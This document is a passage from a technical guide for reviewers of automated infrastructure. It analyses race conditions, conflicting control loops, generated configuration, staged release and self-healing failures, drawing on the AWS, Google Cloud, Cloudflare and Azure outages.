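Repeating the freshness check at each write would have stopped A from replacing plan 150. But the check and the write must be a single step, or another enactor could install a newer plan between them. AWS's DNS service already allows the two to be combined. The lock is a DNS record, and every update begins with a request to delete that record with specific contents. If another enactor has taken the lock, the contents don't match, so the whole update fails. A record containing the current plan number could work the same way. A would try to delete a record containing 99, but the record would contain 150, so A's update would fail.

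The clean-up needed a rule against deleting the plan in use. It compared each plan's age with that of the plan B had just applied, but did not check which plan customers were using. With such a rule, A would still have installed plan 100, and traffic would have followed an outdated list of load balancers until the next update replaced it. According to Howard, AWS's engineers had considered a brief return to an older plan and thought it harmless. Here too, the check and the deletion must be a single step, because otherwise A could put plan 100 into use just after B's clean-up had found it unused.

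The two safeguards protect against different mistakes, so a careful designer would use both. AWS promised to fix the race condition and to add protections against incorrect plans, but its account does not describe those protections.

Another possible precaution is to make fewer changes. Most of the new plans dealt with added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited hours. Howard thinks the race would never have appeared with fewer plans. AWS has considered sending routine updates through a slow lane and keeping a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would rarely use the fast lane, so they could not be sure it would work when they needed it.

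### Control loops that work against each other

Control loops can also fail together without any unlucky order of events. Suppose that n loops measure the same error at the same moment, and that each corrects a share g of it. Together they correct ng times the error, so after one round:

new error = (1 − ng) × old error

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − ng. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so g must be above zero and below 2/n. A single loop with g = 1 removes the whole error in one round. Two such loops multiply the error by −1 each round, and three multiply it by −2.

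Suppose the shop needs twelve servers and has ten. If two programs both control the number of servers, each adds two, which makes fourteen. That is two too many, so each removes two, which brings the number back to ten, and the cycle repeats forever. With three programs, the number goes from ten to sixteen, then to four, then to twenty-eight. The limits in the shop's policy would keep it between ten and sixteen, but it would still swing back and forth.

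Smaller corrections are safer. Two loops with g = 0.9 overshoot, but the error still shrinks by a fifth each round. Adding a third loop with the same setting makes the multiplier −1.7, so the error grows. Installing one more program can therefore destabilise a working system without any change to the existing programs.

The formula applies when the loops act at the same time and each correction takes full effect before the next measurement. If the shop's two programs took turns, one would fix the shortage and the other would find nothing to do. The programs could pass every test while taking turns, then start to oscillate months later when their timers happen to line up. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes this danger for cloud services whose engineers independently choose similar intervals for their control loops. The usual remedies require one engineer or company to understand and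 control all the loops, which is often not the case in a cloud, where a customer's software runs on the provider's software.

Loops with different goals can also disturb each other through side effects. *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks* (Combes, Altman and Altman, 2012) analyses this with a linear model, in which every effect is proportional to its cause. Two loops that are each stable alone become unstable together if their side effects reinforce each other and are stronger than their corrections. For example, suppose each loop reduces its own error at a rate of 1 but increases the other's at a rate of 2. The product of the side effects, 4, exceeds the product of the corrections, 1, so the errors grow.

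Combes and his co-authors found such instability in a model with one base station, the equipment that serves the phones in an area. One loop adjusted radio capacity to keep slow connections rare, while another adjusted how many users to admit to keep downloads quick. When both loops ran together, they were unstable for a large set of targets. In another model, each station adjusted its power to protect its neighbours' coverage, and the probability of instability rose quickly towards 1 as the stations got closer together. The researchers could restore stability near the intended settings by making each loop also respond to its neighbours' errors, but this requires the loops to exchange measurements.

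### Load balancing and handovers in mobile networks

In mobile networks, the usual example of conflicting loops is load balancing and handover tuning. When a phone moves, the network hands it over from one cell to the next. Load balancing shifts the effective border between cells so that crowded cells pass some phones to quieter neighbours. To prevent dropped connections and needless switching, handover tuning sets how much stronger the new cell's signal must be, and for how long, before the phone switches. The two functions change different settings, but all the settings affect where a handover happens. One function can therefore send a phone to a cell and the other can make it leave soon afterwards, which engineers call a ping-pong handover.

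Functions can conflict even when each meets its own goal. Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward (2024), in *Misconfiguration in O-RAN*, plotted data from two neighbouring base stations. Load balancing kept the load even and handover tuning kept lost connections close to zero, but phones made many ping-pong handovers. An overseer who charted only each function's own goal would have missed the conflict. To notice it, the overseer also needs to track something both functions affect, such as the number of ping-pong handovers.

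An obvious remedy is to give one function priority. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) tested this in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, simulating 200 seconds of network operation. When the functions conflicted, the network rejected the lower-priority function's changes and temporarily blocked it from making more.

| | No priority | Load balancing has priority | Handover tuning has priority |
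|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |
| Average user satisfaction | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

In Adamczyk and Kliks's figures, giving handover tuning priority cut ping-pong handovers by only 3% and left lost connections unchanged, though they describe the drop in both as significant. About 60% of handovers were still ping-pong handovers. The figures have no margins of error, so part of the difference could be chance.

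Adamczyk and Kliks also ran a longer simulation with 19 base stations, reported in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023). Prioritizing handover tuning cut total handovers by more than 7% but increased blocked calls. Prioritizing load balancing cut blocked calls by more than 7% but increased lost connections. The choice of priority rule therefore determines which users get worse service, and the network's owners should make it deliberately.

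Conflicts become more common as functions are added. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four functions, which handled load balancing, handover tuning, coverage and energy saving. They counted an average of 118 conflicts per run, and the most severe were between load balancing and handover tuning. Because intervening takes computing time and can disturb other loops, their software intervened immediately in only 20% of conflicts. It postponed a decision in 67% and ignored the rest.

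Wadud and his co-authors emphasise that their software gained 3.9 times as much per intervention as a rule of always intervening. However, the software intervened so seldom that its total gain was lower than that rule's. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost, had the highest total gain. These gains are scores from the researchers' own formula, and nobody has tested the software on a working network.

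Conflicts are harder to predict when the loops use machine learning. Conflict detection usually depends on rules or on dependencies that engineers already know. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that engineers may not be able to analyse an AI controller's decision before the controller acts. A sudden rise in traffic could cause one controller to reroute data, another to add computing capacity and a third to change the radio settings, all at once, and each would alter the conditions the others respond to.

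### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should start with a list of every resource or setting that more than one program can change. The permissions collected for the inventory show which programs these are. Several copies of one program count separately, because AWS's race was between copies of the same enactor. People who can make changes by hand belong on the list too. For the shop, part of the list might look like this:

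| Shared item | Who or what can change it | Harmful sequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock count | Every web server | Two servers read "one pair left", and both sell it | The database checks and lowers the count in a single step |
| The load balancer's list of servers | The health check, the scaling software and the installation program | The scaling software saves an old copy of the list, which puts a broken server back into service | One program owns the list, and the others send it requests |
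| Number of servers in the desired state | The scaling software and the engineer on call | The engineer asks for fifteen before a sale, and the software resets the number to twelve | The engineer changes only the minimum, and the software changes the number |
| The choice of database copy that accepts changes | The failover program and the engineer on call | Each promotes a different copy | Every promotion must first obtain a shared lock and confirm which copy is in charge |

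Some races don't need fixing. DynamoDB, for example, sends some internal lookups to two machines and uses whichever answer arrives first. This race is harmless because either answer will do and neither request changes anything. The reviewer can concentrate on cases where a different order would give a different result.

Only one program should make changes to each setting. This conflicts with the need for redundancy, since that program can fail. Designers can keep several copies of it and let only one act at a time, but the AWS outage shows that they must also prevent a delayed copy from writing old information.

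Allowing only one function to change each setting still doesn't prevent conflicts if different settings have the same effect. Load balancing and handover tuning, for example, change separate settings but still conflict. The international standard for these functions, in *Concepts and background*, therefore treats functions as potentially in conflict when they change the same or associated settings. Adamczyk and Kliks propose grouping the settings that affect the same part of the network, and recording which program changed what, when, and for how long. Software can then compare each new change with those still in effect, but it has to do so quickly because some of these control loops run every ten milliseconds.

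Some conflicts show up only in the network's performance. For these, the reviewer can ask for the programs to be tested together before installation. *PACIFISTA* (2024) describes a system that measures how each control program behaves in a test environment and uses the results to detect conflicts. The operator can then refuse to install a program that would cause too much trouble. In 2024, Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues knew of no controller platform that could detect such conflicts while running.

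Finding race conditions requires methods that systematically vary the order of events. A model checker is a program that tries every possible order in a simplified description of a system. An engineer lists the steps of each process and writes an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the plan in use still exists". If some order breaks the invariant, the checker lists the steps that led to the failure.

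Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modeled the outage from AWS's public account, with one planner and two enactors. The checker stored 23,201 states and found an order in which the slower enactor installs an old plan and the faster one deletes it. Younas removed the fault by combining the critical steps into one that no other process could interrupt.

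A model checker can find a race only if the model separates the right steps. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* describes using ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+, another language for such models. The translation treated all of an enactor's work as a single step, so no race could appear. Splitting that work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up revealed the race. A reviewer should therefore ask how the engineers chose the steps, as well as whether the model passed.

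Both models were written after the outage, by people who already knew what to look for. There is also some evidence that model checking finds faults in advance. In an online discussion of the outage, Markus quoted Amazon's published description of DynamoDB, which credits the method with catching, before the code went into use, "subtle bugs" in how the service copies data. AWS had no such model of the DNS software.

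Testing in random order has the advantage of running the real code. A test program controls the processes, picks at random which one takes the next step, and records its choices so that engineers can replay a failure. If each process is equally likely to be picked, the test will rarely reveal a fault like AWS's, in which one enactor waited while another did a lot of work. With two enactors, the chance of a particular one waiting for twenty steps in a row is about one in a million. The test program should therefore sometimes hold one process back. During tests, engineers can also shorten the age limit for deleting old plans, so that a shorter delay is enough to cause the fault.

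AWS built its own TLA+ model after the outage and found that the original design of the DNS software was correct. The code had diverged from the design in small details over the years, so Howard doubts a model made at the start would have prevented the outage. His team used an AI assistant to compare the new model with the code that had been running. Some of the differences were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. A reviewer who receives a model as evidence should ask when somebody last compared it with the code in use.

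## Checking how the system changes its own settings

The DNS plans behind the AWS outage were settings that software had written. A reviewer has to find out where such settings come from, how fast they spread, and how the owners would remove a bad one.

### Desired state and reconciliation

Reconciliation is the process of making a system match its desired state. Kubernetes is a common example of a system that does this. It is free software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A person writes a specification of the desired state, such as "twelve copies of the web server, version 41". A program called a controller then runs a control loop for as long as the cluster operates. On each pass, it reads the desired state, compares it with what is running, acts to reduce any difference, and records the result. For example, if it counts only ten copies, it requests two more.

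Controllers often act only through other components. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* describes a controller for one-off tasks. It has a central server create a record of each program to be run, and other components detect the records and start the programs. Each controller handles one aspect of the cluster, and what one controller writes can become the desired state for another.

The main benefit is that a controller doesn't need to remember what happened before. Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, documentation for a toolkit for writing controllers, describes a function that may run at any time and needs only the name of the object to check. Suppose twelve servers should be running, two are missing, and the controller crashes after starting one of them. Its replacement counts eleven and starts one more. A script that always starts two servers would be less safe, because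 rerunning it after the crash would leave thirteen.

The written description also helps the owners oversee the system. They can review a change to the description before it takes effect, keep old versions, and compare any machine with it. The machines are harder to inspect because a cluster may never reach a stable state, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so a snapshot may be out of date a minute later.

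But a controller can undo an engineer's repair. In the simplest case, described in LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?*, someone deletes a running copy of a program and a controller creates another. This helps if the deletion was accidental, but not if the person had a good reason for it. Suppose version 41 of the shop's pages shows wrong prices, and an engineer puts version 40 back on all twelve servers by hand. On its next pass, the controller finds that the servers don't match the description and reinstalls version 41. It may not raise an alarm, because correcting differences is its ordinary work.

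The repair lasts only if the engineer changes the description. If another program generates the description, that program will overwrite the change the next time it runs, so the engineer must correct the program or its inputs. A manual change to a setting that the description leaves out survives until the software replaces the machine, perhaps weeks later, when everybody has forgotten the change. A reviewer can pick a few important settings and ask an engineer to show where they would have to make a lasting correction to each.

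### Errors in stated goals

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess warned about mistakes in setting goals, because a controller enforces a wrong description as persistently as a right one. They also promised that self-management would greatly reduce human errors.

Automation can make errors rarer but more harmful. Suppose an engineer types a database address into each of the shop's ten servers, with a 1% chance of a mistake each time. The chance that at least one server is wrong is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, but if only one is wrong, the other nine can handle ordinary traffic. If the engineer instead types the address once, into the description, and software copies it to all ten servers, the chance of a mistake falls to 1%, but a mistake takes the whole shop offline because every server gets the same wrong address. The average number of wrong servers per change is 0.1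 in both cases.

The best argument for the automated version is that the single entry is easier to check. Kephart and Chess wanted to help people state goals correctly, and to make systems behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. To protect against wrong goals, they wanted systems to guard against any that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the resources available. Before acting on the shop's settings, software could reject a minimum of twenty servers with a maximum of ten as inconsistent, a minimum of 10,000 as implausible, a minimum of zero as dangerous, and a minimum of forty as impossible if the supplier had only thirty.

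Kephart and Chess also expected errors in policies to be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system's behaviour only indirectly. They noted that an attacker who altered a policy would gain the same leverage over the system as its owners. Two outages in 2025 tested most of these ideas.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google runs a program called Service Control in each region of its cloud. It checks that every request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Each region has its own database of quotas and policies. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied any change to all of these databases almost at once.

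Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release caused no problems at first because the new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none was made until 12 June. At about 10:45 am Pacific time that day, a change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

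Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had built a "red button" to switch off the new check, and had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all read the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Products that depended on Service Control took longer. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's public timeline, gives the incident's total length as seven hours and 27 minutes.

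Several checks could have prevented or limited this. A rule against blank fields would have rejected the record, and proper error handling would have kept Service Control running despite it. According to Google, a feature flag, which is a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault in testing. Copying the record to one region first would have confined the crash to that region.

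Google promised to copy such data in steps, and to let Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. If a quota check fails open, the worst result is that some customers exceed their limit for an hour. But Service Control also checks authorisation, and letting unauthorised requests through could be far worse than an outage, so the owners have to decide for each check whether it should fail open.

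### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The model that calculates the score needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request used in the calculation. Software generated this file from a database query every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, so that the model could keep up with attackers.

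Cloudflare (2025) published an account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that generated the file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, so the file filled with duplicates. The software that routes traffic had memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample when about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded the limit, the software had no way to handle the error, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, and does not explain how it passed 200.)

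The engineers were updating the database one part at a time. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file otherwise. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Updating the database gradually made the cause harder to find, and it did not limit the damage because the file went everywhere at once.

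Errors began at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The engineers did not identify the file as the cause until 13:37. At 14:24, they stopped the software from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored an old one across the network. If the software had still been running, it could have replaced the good file with a bad one within five minutes. Most traffic had been failing for about three hours by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

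Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A system that keeps running without valid settings can also do harm, and people may take longer to notice.

The Google outage closely fits Kephart and Chess's warning, because one bad policy record stopped a service worldwide. At Cloudflare, the mistake was an old assumption about what a query would return, not a wrongly stated goal, so the warning should cover everything software generates from a goal as well as the goal itself. Their prediction about tracing held up less well, as tracing took ten minutes at Google and more than two hours at Cloudflare. Neither outage can test the claim that self-management reduces human errors, because incident reports don't include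 the mistakes that automation prevented.

### The arithmetic of staged release

Both companies took care when releasing software but not when changing settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software first to its employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans, and that its systems could withdraw the software automatically. But changes to settings reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare called this speed useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

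The benefit of going more slowly is easy to calculate. Let one fleet-minute be the damage done when every machine is faulty for one minute. If a bad setting takes ten minutes to detect and the owners can then remove it immediately, the cost depends on how many machines have it during those ten minutes:

| Release plan | What happens before detection | Cost in fleet-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | 100% faulty for ten minutes | 10 |
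| 1%, then wait at least ten minutes | 1% faulty for ten minutes | 0.1 |
| 1%, then 10%, five minutes each | 1% for five minutes, 10% for five | 0.55 |
| 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 100%, two minutes each | Every machine faulty by the eighth minute | 3.72 |

The last plan has the most stages but saves the least of the three, because the release keeps spreading to more of the fleet before anyone can detect the fault. The wait between stages should be at least as long as detection takes. Slow removal of the fault raises every figure in proportion. If Google's outage had stayed in 1% of its fleet for the full 40 minutes, it would have caused 0.4 fleet-minutes of outage instead of up to 40.

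These figures assume that a fault shows up as quickly on a few machines as on all of them. A crash usually does, but a rare fault may not. Suppose a setting breaks the service for one customer in 1,000, and the first stage covers 500 customers. The chance that none of them is affected is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the bad setting will probably pass to the next stage. Google's new code passed through every region because nothing triggered it. Engineers should therefore trigger new code deliberately in the first stage.

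Waiting also delays good changes. Cloudflare generated a new version of its bot file every five minutes, so if each version had waited ten minutes at the first stage, two newer ones would have appeared before it moved on. The company would have to send out fewer versions or let releases overlap, as it already does with the software that runs customers' programs. It deployed that software more than 50 times in one week in 2026.

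Delay does the most harm when the change is a security fix. Holding a fix at 1% of machines for ten minutes leaves the other 99% exposed, which is 9.9 fleet-minutes of exposure. If the fix is faulty, the same wait prevents 9.9 fleet-minutes of outage. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when a faulty fix is more likely, or would do more harm, than an attack in those ten minutes. Cloudflare misjudged this on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the bot file outage. It rushed out a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

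### The rush to patch in late 2026

The number of security fixes, or patches, in Microsoft's monthly release rose sharply during 2026. Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025) counted 170 in October 2025, then a record. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) gives totals of 208 for June 2026, 621 for July, 398 for August and 972 for September. For October, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) counted 1,411, though other counts differ by a few. Microsoft attributes the rise to AI, including its own system that searches its code for flaws.

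Organisations have little time to test so many changes. According to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026), American federal agencies had three days to deal with one flaw that attackers were already using. Patches can also do damage. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September to fix what that month's patches had broken.

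In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and others all had failures within about a week. Several commentators blamed hurried patching. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security said in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Senator Mark Warner similarly argued that systems weren't built for this pace of change. Jane Fraser, the head of Citigroup, put the volume of software changes at five to ten times the usual level, according to Inc. Russia.

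The organisations' own explanations only partly support the claim that hurried security patching caused the outages. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists a newly installed router at the FAA, an internal software bug at JPMorgan, an unspecified update at Apple, and routine maintenance at the National Security Agency. Microsoft blamed an old defect that appeared under heavy load. Some of these involve a change to a system, but a new router is not a security patch. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes most of the outages to upgrades that went wrong, a broader category than hurried patches. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found no public evidence that patches for flaws found by AI had caused all the incidents.

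People also disagree about whether the outages had a common cause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was no indication so far that they were related. Analysts at the research firm Forrester, quoted in ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*, called them "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said pure coincidence was statistically improbable and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency.

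Marlin's argument depends on how often such outages normally happen, and nobody in this debate gave that rate. Suppose 500 organisations are prominent enough for their failures to make national news. If each has a serious outage every two years on average, about a third of all weeks will have six or more by chance. If each has one every ten years, fewer than one week in a thousand will.

Patching could also have contributed to the outages without any shared fault. If every organisation makes five times as many changes and the same proportion go wrong, those changes will cause five times as many outages, all technically unrelated. That would reconcile Clayton's testimony with his other remark, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that the outages came from many institutions patching and upgrading old systems. This remains a hypothesis until the organisations publish how many changes they made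 and which failed.

Most patches can probably wait for a staged release. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) quotes a researcher who advises starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are using. But past attacks may understate the risk of waiting, since Google has warned that attackers now use AI to work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack. Cloudflare argues that the design of the system around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch. If other defences block the attack, the owners have time to test the patch.

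### Checking generated settings

A reviewer should first ask which rules a generated setting must pass before any machine uses it. Required fields must not be blank, and numbers must be within limits the receiving program can handle. Cloudflare's limit of 200 was in the program that read the file, so a bad file could spread across the network before anything checked its length. Comparing a new setting with the previous version also helps. The shop could hold any new price list that changes more than a tenth of its prices until a person has looked at it. These checks won't catch a mistake that looks reasonable, such as one pair of boots at €80 instead of €90.

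To check staged release, the reviewer needs a list of everything that still reaches all machines at once, because owners tend to stage their software but overlook data files, quotas, permissions and emergency switches. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a system that releases settings gradually, watches for errors and withdraws a bad change automatically. Cloudflare claims in its *Code Orange* report on the finished work that the same bot file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this. Cloudflare also writes that changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", so a reviewer would ask about the exceptions. In January 2026, while the work was under way, an error in an automated routing policy made a Cloudflare router in Miami announce routes it should not have.

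Whether software can safely return to the last good version of its settings depends on how engineers define "good". During the Cloudflare outage, good and bad files alternated, so the previous file might also have been bad. The software should return to a version that ran without errors for some minimum time, and each machine should keep a copy of that version in case the network fails. Cloudflare's systems now keep using the old settings when they cannot read new ones. If no old settings are available, they either let traffic through or block it, depending on which the engineers judged safer for that product. The reviewer should ask for a trial in which engineers deliberately release a broken setting to a few machines and measure how long they take to return to the good version.

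Every change also needs a record of which person or program made it, when and why, along with the old and new values. For a generated setting, the record should include the inputs and the version of the program that produced it. At Cloudflare, such a record could have linked the first bad file to the permissions change made 23 minutes before the errors began. Google's accounts of its outage show how easily this information gets lost. In its preliminary analysis, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but in its full report it wrote only that a policy change "was inserted", without identifying who or what inserted it.

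Finally, the owners need a way to freeze changes. After its outage, Google stopped all changes to Service Control and all manual policy changes until it could make the system safe. A freeze has to cover every program that can write the setting, including the controllers that would reverse an engineer's repair. A freeze also stops useful work. If the shop froze its number of servers during a sale, nothing would replace the ones that broke. The engineers should know in advance which functions they can freeze separately and how long the system can run without each one.

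## Checking what automatic repair does when it goes wrong

When software automatically replaces a broken server, it changes a running system that already has a fault. Most of these repairs succeed, but a failed one can turn a small fault into a large outage, sometimes even when the software works as its designers intended.

Power lines are an example of automatic repair working well. When a tree falls on a line, a circuit breaker cuts the power to everybody on it, and without automation they all wait until a crew has found the damage. On an automated line, sensors locate the damaged section and software opens the switches on either side of it. Other switches then connect the undamaged sections beyond it to a working line nearby. If a line has four sections with 250 customers each and the tree falls on the second, the software can restore power to 750 customers within minutes, while the other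 250 wait for the crew.

The US Department of Energy collected results from five utilities in 2013 and 2014 and reported that such systems cut the number of customers who lost power by up to 45% and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51%. These are the best results, so a typical utility would gain less.

This workaround depends on spare capacity elsewhere. In the example, the neighbouring line has to take on 500 extra customers. If it can carry only 300 more, its own breaker opens and the repair causes a second power cut.

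### The five steps of a repair

Self-healing software goes through five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Detect. The software notices that something has failed. It can miss a fault, notice it late, or report one in a healthy component. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, and it could have managed without its account-data service if that service had stopped responding. But the service responded with invalid data, so the support centre locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.
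2. Diagnose. The software infers the cause and can blame the wrong component. If the shop's load balancer can't reach a server, the server may have crashed, or a cable may have come loose.
3. Choose a repair. A repair can fit the diagnosis and still be wrong for the conditions. Removing a slow server is sensible on a quiet afternoon but may be disastrous during a sale.
4. Carry it out. The repair can stop halfway, often because it needs something that is also broken. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, replaces its host machines if their credentials expire. AWS could not start new machines during the outage, so the replacements stalled and left groups of machines unusable. AWS finished restoring them more than 14 hours after new machines were starting normally again.
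5. Verify. The software confirms that the service works. Its test can be too narrow, for example if it checks that a server has started but not that customers can reach it.

A reviewer can ask for the evidence behind every step of each repair in the inventory. Owners usually have plenty of evidence about detection, because alarms produce records, but fewer can show how often a diagnosis was right.

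### How Azure moved a fault to healthy servers

Repairs went wrong at several of these steps on 29 February 2012 at Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) explains that customers' programs ran on virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Several can share one physical server. Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with a controller that moved virtual machines away from failed servers.

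Every new virtual machine contained a program, called an agent, that began by creating a security certificate valid for one year. The agent worked out the expiry date by adding one to the year. On leap day this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. The agent could not create the certificate, so it shut itself down.

The physical server waited 25 minutes for a response from the agent, then restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures it reported a hardware fault, on the assumption that a software fault would have produced an error message. The controller then moved all of that server's virtual machines to healthy servers. Each move required a new certificate, so the agents failed there too, and 75 minutes later those servers also reported hardware faults.

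A fault that spreads this way grows quickly. If each condemned server's virtual machines go to five other servers, the number of newly condemned servers multiplies by five every 75 minutes. One server leads to 5 more, then 25, 125 and 625, so most of a 1,000-server cluster is lost within five hours. Azure's clusters failed sooner because many were installing an update that created new virtual machines everywhere at once.

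Simple statistics could have corrected the diagnosis. Suppose a cluster normally has one hardware failure a day. If failures are independent, the chance of five or more in the same 75 minutes is about three in a billion. When many servers fail together, a shared cause such as software, power or a faulty check is far more likely than separate hardware failures. Moving work between servers won't fix a shared cause.

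The fault stopped spreading because the system limited how many servers it could remove. When the number of servers marked for removal in a cluster reached a threshold, the controller stopped all automatic repairs and software updates there, and alarms alerted staff. The first clusters reached the threshold at 5:15 pm Pacific time on 28 February, 75 minutes after the fault appeared. Engineers found the bug 83 minutes later. They then blocked customers worldwide from starting, changing or enlarging their applications, because any new virtual machine would have failed.

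The engineers' own repair caused a further outage. Seven clusters had just begun the update, so the engineers decided to return them to older software with a corrected agent. They tried this on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy. Then they installed the package on every server in the seven clusters at once, bypassing the usual gradual release. It contained a networking component that was incompatible with the older software, and nobody had tested whether the virtual machines could reach the network. Every virtual machine in those clusters lost its connection, including those that had been working. Most were running again about five hours later, but staff spent the rest of the day repairing damaged servers by hand.

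Microsoft promised to distinguish software faults from hardware faults and to report failed agents sooner. Its account also shows why verification has to test what customers use. A single network request to the test server would have revealed the problem.

### How removing servers overloads the rest

Azure's repairs carried a bug from one server to another, but repair can also spread failure among servers with no bug at all. If N servers can each handle c requests a second and customers send L requests a second, automation can safely remove at most

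N − L/c

servers. The online shop on an ordinary afternoon has N = 10, c = 100 and L = 800, so the answer is two. With two servers gone, the other eight run at exactly their capacity.

If a faulty health check removes a third server, the remaining seven each receive about 114 requests a second. Each can handle only 100, so its queue grows by about 14 requests a second. After 35 seconds, 500 requests are waiting and a new one takes five seconds to reach the front. If the health check waits in the same queue and allows five seconds for an answer, it fails on a healthy server. The load balancer removes that server, which leaves six with about 133 requests a second each, and their queues grow more than twice as fast. This is a cascading failure, in which each lost component puts more load on the rest.

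Two is also too high a working limit. The shop's policy allows 90 requests a second per server, and 10 − 800/90 is about 1.1, so the shop can lose only one server without breaking the policy. The limit also changes with demand. At 500 requests a second, the shop could lose five servers and the rest could still handle the load, but at 950 it could not spare any. A fixed limit of two would be needlessly strict at night and too loose during a rush, so the software should recalculate the limit from current demand.

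### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some overloads continue after the original problem has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named these metastable failures in 2021. Retries, which are repeated attempts after a request fails, could cause one at the shop.

Suppose the shop's phone app waits five seconds for an answer and then tries again, up to twice. Normally nobody needs to retry, and the shop's ten servers receive 800 requests a second and can handle 1,000. Then a network fault cuts the shop off for a minute. When the connection returns, new requests and retries together could reach 3 × 800 = 2,400 a second. The queues grow until everyone waits more than five seconds. The servers are then working at full speed on requests that the app has already given up on, so nearly every request fails and causes more retries. These retries keep the shop down even though the network has recovered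 and all ten servers are healthy.

To recover without help, the shop must be able to handle every request and both its retries, so 3L ≤ 1,000, or at most 333 requests a second. Between 333 and 1,000, the shop works normally until something disturbs it, and then it may not recover. Bronson and colleagues call this state "vulnerable". The shop is vulnerable every ordinary afternoon, and a chart of its load would show nothing unusual.

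Adding servers would not solve the problem either, because the shop would need 24 to handle 2,400 requests a second and the owners' policy allows at most 20. Health checks would make the overload worse by removing the overloaded servers. The shop needs less traffic, either because customers give up or because the load balancer turns some of them away.

Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures and in 2022 described 22 of them at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade to this kind of failure. Companies tend to publish accounts of only their worst outages, so these figures can't show how common metastable failures are among smaller ones.

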